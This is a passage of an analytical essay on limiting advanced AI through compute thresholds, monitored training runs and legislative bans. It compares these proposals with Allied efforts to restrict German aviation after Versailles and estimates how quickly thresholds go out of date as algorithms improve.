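Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They think military AI systems will look much like civil ones, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. Governments will probably refuse that access, because the same methods will be used in many other weapons and commercial products. They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable problems, even if governments come to understand the technology well and would all benefit from restraint.

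This is a forecast, not a result from their data, which end in 2020 and do not include AI. It also treats AI mainly as finished systems. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Hickey, who works at OpenAI, applies the theory to foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hickey agrees that distinguishability is generally low but finds that it varies with the stage of development. A model trained to help with medical diagnosis might be adapted to treat battlefield casualties, and one built for customer service might analyse intelligence reports. Hickey considers computing power the most promising input to monitor, although the same computers can run climate models or military simulations.

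Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capability. Governments would watch what others do with a technology without trying to limit what they develop or own. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by banning only the use of gas in war, with no inspection of chemical plants.

Vaynman and Volpe admit that under rules on behaviour, other governments can respond to a violation only after the damage. That would have been a serious defect in a treaty on German rearmament, because most of the Luftwaffe's growth took place in factories and training schools, where a rule on the use of bombers would not have applied. Rules on behaviour seem better suited to limited, repeated harms, such as cyber attacks, than to a force that a government builds for years before using it on a large scale.

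### Training clusters as industrial sites

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is more hopeful about detection, at least for the near future. Daley points out that training a leading model takes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips. Such a cluster is much easier to find than a chemist working on a new gas, because it needs a lot of electricity, cooling and networking equipment, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

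Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would have warning of the other's progress. This is a more modest aim than capping what either could build.

Such an agreement would avoid part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors would have to establish how large a training run was, but not whether it had a military purpose. The Versailles ban on German submarines had a similar advantage because it covered commercial ones too. The disadvantage is that such rules also bind civil users, though Daley's scheme would let them continue their work if they declared it and accepted monitoring.

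Disclosure remains a serious obstacle to inspection, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work, and how a leading company organises its research. AI makes this worse, because monitors could use it to infer more from apparently harmless records, including ones they had stored years earlier.

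Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring tools could therefore make agreement harder.

Daley proposes a partial remedy called "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that monitors learn whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country could check what the monitors had collected and kept. Managed access similarly limits what inspectors learn at a chemical plant, where the host can simply cover a machine. Daley acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that filtering would work for advanced computing against a hostile state.

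Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Developers can get better results from the same amount of compute, and they can improve some models by letting them run longer when answering a question. A developer might also divide a training run among several companies or countries. German aircraft makers got round the 1922 definitions in much the same ways.

Even with good measurements, governments would still have to make a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Scientists could estimate how often an earthquake might be mistaken for a test, but each government had to decide how much uncertainty it could accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement would face the same dispute. Daley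 also notes that a country confident of gaining a lasting lead would have little reason to sign.

Evidence that arrives after a developer has trained and copied a model comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training. Daley also wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond, a plan Britain and France lacked in 1933.

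## Can advanced AI be limited while commercial AI grows?

Several American proposals from 2026 would slow or stop work on the most capable AI systems while companies kept selling ordinary ones. The difficulty is that the people and equipment behind the permitted products can also make the restricted ones, as the Allies found with German aviation. Governments could set the limit at several points, from the computing power used to train a model to how a company uses the finished model in its own research.

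### The proposals

Compute thresholds are already law in some places. California's SB 53, an AI safety law of 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵ operations. Both laws allow developers to exceed the threshold but require those that do to manage certain risks and report on them.

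In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that the tools for a coordinated slowdown do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not propose a limit themselves. The signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

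Amodei has since gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

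The speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, by at least six weeks.

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence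 Act*, the sponsors' own summary, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements to the same end.

Most schemes for such agreements rely on monitoring chips. One of them, Plan A, would have developers publish their improvements in training methods. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the plan, its designers thought this would be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit the improvements.

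### How a threshold goes out of date

Compute thresholds are simple to apply, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training methods become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

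where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the amount needed today and *g* is 6. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now. The last column assumes a cluster of 1,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip manages in training.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Training time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 8 years |
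| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 13 days |

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore soon stop limiting this capability. After three years, a developer could reach the same capability with less than half a per cent of the permitted compute.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold as methods improve, as Baker (2023) suggests in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. But after three years the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²³ operations, not far above the roughly 3 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Most commercial models would exceed it, and regulators would have to monitor any business or university with a thousand chips.

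The 1922 definitions went out of date because German airliners improved until they exceeded the limits. AI thresholds are going out of date in the opposite way, as developers build ever more capable models that stay below them. A falling threshold would recreate the German problem by covering more ordinary products every year, until the industry and its customers wanted it removed.

The fixed threshold has already begun to fail. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

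Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead. It expects this to affect its own models more than those of most competitors, which makes the advice easier to trust. But at Ho and colleagues' rate, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

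Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree on the limits and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback.

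A model's capabilities can differ greatly from what its loss would suggest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. The Allies had a similar experience when they approved the G 24 airliner's airframe with weak engines and Junkers then fitted stronger ones.

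### How long could a monitored pause last?

The user backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter concluded that hidden projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models but not all, so the strongest ones may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

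A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose inspectors can find every cluster able to do more than *U* operations in one training run. A hidden project can then reach the capability after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/U)}{\ln g}$$

years. If the capability needs 10²⁶ operations and a hidden cluster can manage 10²⁴, the pause is safe for about 2.6 years at sixfold progress. If the capability needs only 3 × 10²⁵, the figure drops to 1.9 years. And if the pause also slowed algorithmic progress to threefold a year, the original 2.6 years would become 4.2.

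These inputs are illustrative, but the formula suggests that slowing research on algorithms could extend a pause more than somewhat better inspection would. Inspection that could find hidden clusters half as large would add less than five months. This result also counts against Plan A's rule on publication, since a hidden project would get each published improvement without doing the research itself.

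### Would the Sanders–Casar ban catch today's products?

A government could avoid thresholds by banning dangerous capabilities directly. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach, but Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

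Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. By that description, the leading companies' current models would be illegal under the bill. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Schlangen is probably right about the wording of the bill. A model that writes and tests software for a bank can do the same for an AI company, and developers do not make a separate research version that the law could ban. The definition of superintelligence is also broad. Cappelletti describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, but the sponsors' summary also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so.

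The clause about modification treats something that could be converted into a weapon as if it already were one, much as Groves did when he said that a Gotha bomber without bomb racks was still a Gotha. That makes sense where conversion is quick. But nearly all the civil aircraft the Allies had approved by 1921 were former military machines, so Groves's test would have grounded most of German civil aviation.

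A ban that covered commercial AI would meet far more opposition than the Versailles ban on all submarines, which the sponsors might cite as evidence that broad bans are easier to enforce. The submarine ban sacrificed hardly any trade. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

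Casar has since suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The new bill would need to define that term, which Schlangen notes the current bill uses once and never defines.

### Limiting research and sparing products

Other proposals would leave current products unrestricted and limit the work that improves the next models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log everything its chips do and then limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent serves customers.

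They concede that companies could cheat a simple version of this accounting, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check such measurements.

Limiting advanced AI while commercial AI grows requires deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition but admit that the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than leave out real capabilities research. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer some exemptions, because companies could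 then spend the remaining compute on safety and outsiders would keep access to the models. They would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these proved too hard to judge.

The exemption for product development is the most likely to cause problems, because a company that improves a model's programming ability for paying customers also improves a tool for AI research. An auditor who read every log could still see only honest commercial work. Betz's studies of wind turbines in Göttingen similarly advanced the theory of propellers.

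Commercial growth would also weaken a limit on the share of compute used for research, even if nobody cheated. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If its compute grows at that rate, a 20 per cent share after about ten months will be as large as the 66 per cent share was at the start. The limit would still slow progress, because it would hold research to less than a third of what it would otherwise have been. But the amount of research would keep rising as the company sold more, unless the permitted share kept shrinking.

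Amodei's waiting period also leaves products alone, since customers could use a new model while the company's own researchers waited. It restricts a use of AI, and only someone inside the company could tell whether staff were obeying it. In 1932 the French wanted international airlines to have foreign directors, who might have noticed pilots leaving for bombing courses. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have a similar role, and would probably be better at it because Amodei wants them to have much the same access as employees.

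The wait is short, even given how fast the field moves. At sixfold progress a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in 60 days and by a little over a third in 90. A rival outside the rules would gain that much of an advantage, but evaluators would have two or three months to look for dangerous behaviour before the model began to shape its successor.

### What would remain after a ban?

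The Allies destroyed German bombers but left the designers, who mattered more in 1933. A ban on advanced AI would likewise leave developers with their staff, training data and software. They would also keep their chips and their models' weights unless the ban specifically dealt with these. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them.

No government has tried such a ban, so the times below are rough estimates based on how companies train models today.

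| What developers still have | What they must do to resume | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and the weights of a finished model | Load the model and run it | Hours or days |
| Chips and a partly trained model | Restart the training run and finish it | Weeks to a few months |
| Chips, staff, software and data, but no weights | Train a new model from the beginning | Three to six months |
| Staff, software and data, but no advanced chips | Buy chips and equip data centres | One to three years |
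| Staff and data, with no chip supplier willing to sell | Build a chip industry | Five years or more |

Better methods would shorten these times. If a training run takes 100 days now, a year of sixfold progress would cut it to about 17 days on the same chips. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

By comparison, Germany took more than a year to get its first Ju 52 bombers into service, and years longer to train enough crews. Only removing chips would give governments as much warning as Germany's neighbours had. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, but deleting one set of weights would delay a company by only a few months if it kept everything else. Deletion would achieve even less if someone had already copied the weights.

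Commercial AI also shortens the time needed to return to restricted AI development. Most of the chips that serve customers can also train models, though clusters built for customers sometimes lack the fast connections that a large training run needs. A company or government that wanted to move quickly could cut off customers and switch the chips to research. In 1938, Krauch expected to divert the nitrogen in Germany's fertiliser exports in a similar way. Commercial work also keeps engineers in practice at running large clusters, whereas the Reichswehr had to pay for secret schools and a base in Russia to preserve comparable military skills.

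### How the two cases differ

The Allies imposed their limits on a defeated country and at first had troops on its soil. The United States and China would have to agree to a treaty as equals. Neither could threaten to occupy the other's industrial districts, and either could refuse inspectors. But a treaty between equals would not cause the resentment that led many British officials to think the German limits unfair. Each party would also gain something from the other's restraint, whereas Germany had no reason to value limits that applied only to itself.

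National laws on AI differ from both. German ministries helped aircraft firms evade the 1922 definitions because they wanted the aircraft. An American regulator can subpoena American companies and take them to court, and the government would not normally help them cheat. That could change if the armed forces or intelligence agencies wanted the restricted models.

The supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated, which gives governments a large advantage the Allies lacked. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. German firms, by contrast, could build an airframe in dozens of places. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China. A similar policy for Germany would have meant controlling engines, the part its industry found hardest to improve quickly,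 while letting commercial aviation grow. In both cases, controlling new supplies does nothing about equipment already sold.

Baker finds some encouragement in nuclear arms control. Its strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, though they have faced only a few serious attempts at cheating. An earlier system focused on sites that governments declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker concludes that methods of checking chips without exposing secrets still need a lot of work, and that an AI agreement could start with incomplete verification so long as inspectors had the authority to close gaps later. The German record supports this advice, since Allied inspection took the opposite course, starting with broad powers and growing weaker.

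Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more doubtful. They cite three differences from nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified: private companies lead the development of AI, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can measure something physical, such as the neutrons from a warhead, but no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. They suspect it is too early for formal arms control and suggest starting with exchanges of information. The lack of such a test is a stronger objection to limits on capability than to limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

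The role of private companies may be the most important difference from Germany. Luft Hansa depended on subsidies, so the German government could have shrunk civil aviation by ending them. AI companies get their money from customers and investors, so governments cannot slow them that way. These companies have also already built computing clusters on a huge scale. The German state had to pay for most of its aircraft factories after 1933, whereas a government that wanted advanced AI quickly would find most of the clusters it needed already running.

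Successful companies do have more to lose by cheating. Junkers was close to bankruptcy for much of the 1920s and needed secret military orders. A company with a large legal business would risk its customers, its staff and perhaps its existence, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar want the corporate death penalty.

Finally, AI can be deployed much faster than aircraft. The Luftwaffe had to build every bomber and train every crew, which took most of the six years to 1939. A developer with a trained model can run thousands of copies on whatever chips it has, so a violation could grow from one successful training run to large-scale use in days.

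### Futile limits or useful time?

On a pessimistic reading, any limit that lets commercial AI keep growing will fail. The 10²⁶ threshold was failing to cover frontier models within about a year of SB 53, better algorithms favour hidden projects, and companies could switch their chips from serving customers to research almost at once. The German case offers some support, since the Allies gave up the 1922 definitions after four years and Germany announced an air force less than nine years after that.

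But the pessimists' own evidence shows that limits can work for a time before they expire. The building ban of 1920–22 stopped most German aircraft production. The hidden project in the calculation above still needs about two years to catch up, which is a long time in a field moving this fast. Nesov points out that even with the latest improvements, a developer may need about 10²⁶ operations to match one of Anthropic's strongest models.

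Amodei and *Pacing the Frontier* take a more hopeful view and favor slowing AI down for a while and making good use of the time. This view fits the German evidence better, but it depends on when the delay comes and what people do with it. The Allies gained most of their delay in the early 1920s, when Germany was in no position to rearm, and they had given up both the limits and the inspectors by the time Hitler took power.

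A slowdown in AI therefore seems most valuable shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, such as the ability to automate AI research. AI developers would need the time to learn how to control their models, whereas Germany's neighbours needed it to rearm or enforce the treaty. Much of the work on control takes place in the same companies, and on the same chips, as the work being slowed. This is a good argument for the exemption that lets companies spend their remaining compute on safety, even though the exemption makes the rules harder to audit.

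The German case also supports Pachocki's idea of tying each limit to a milestone in understanding and monitoring, even though loss is a flawed measure. Under such a rule, a company that had not done the safety work would not be able to go on just because time had passed. The Allies ended their ban on building aircraft once Germany had surrendered its old warplanes, without agreeing what they would do if it began to build new ones.
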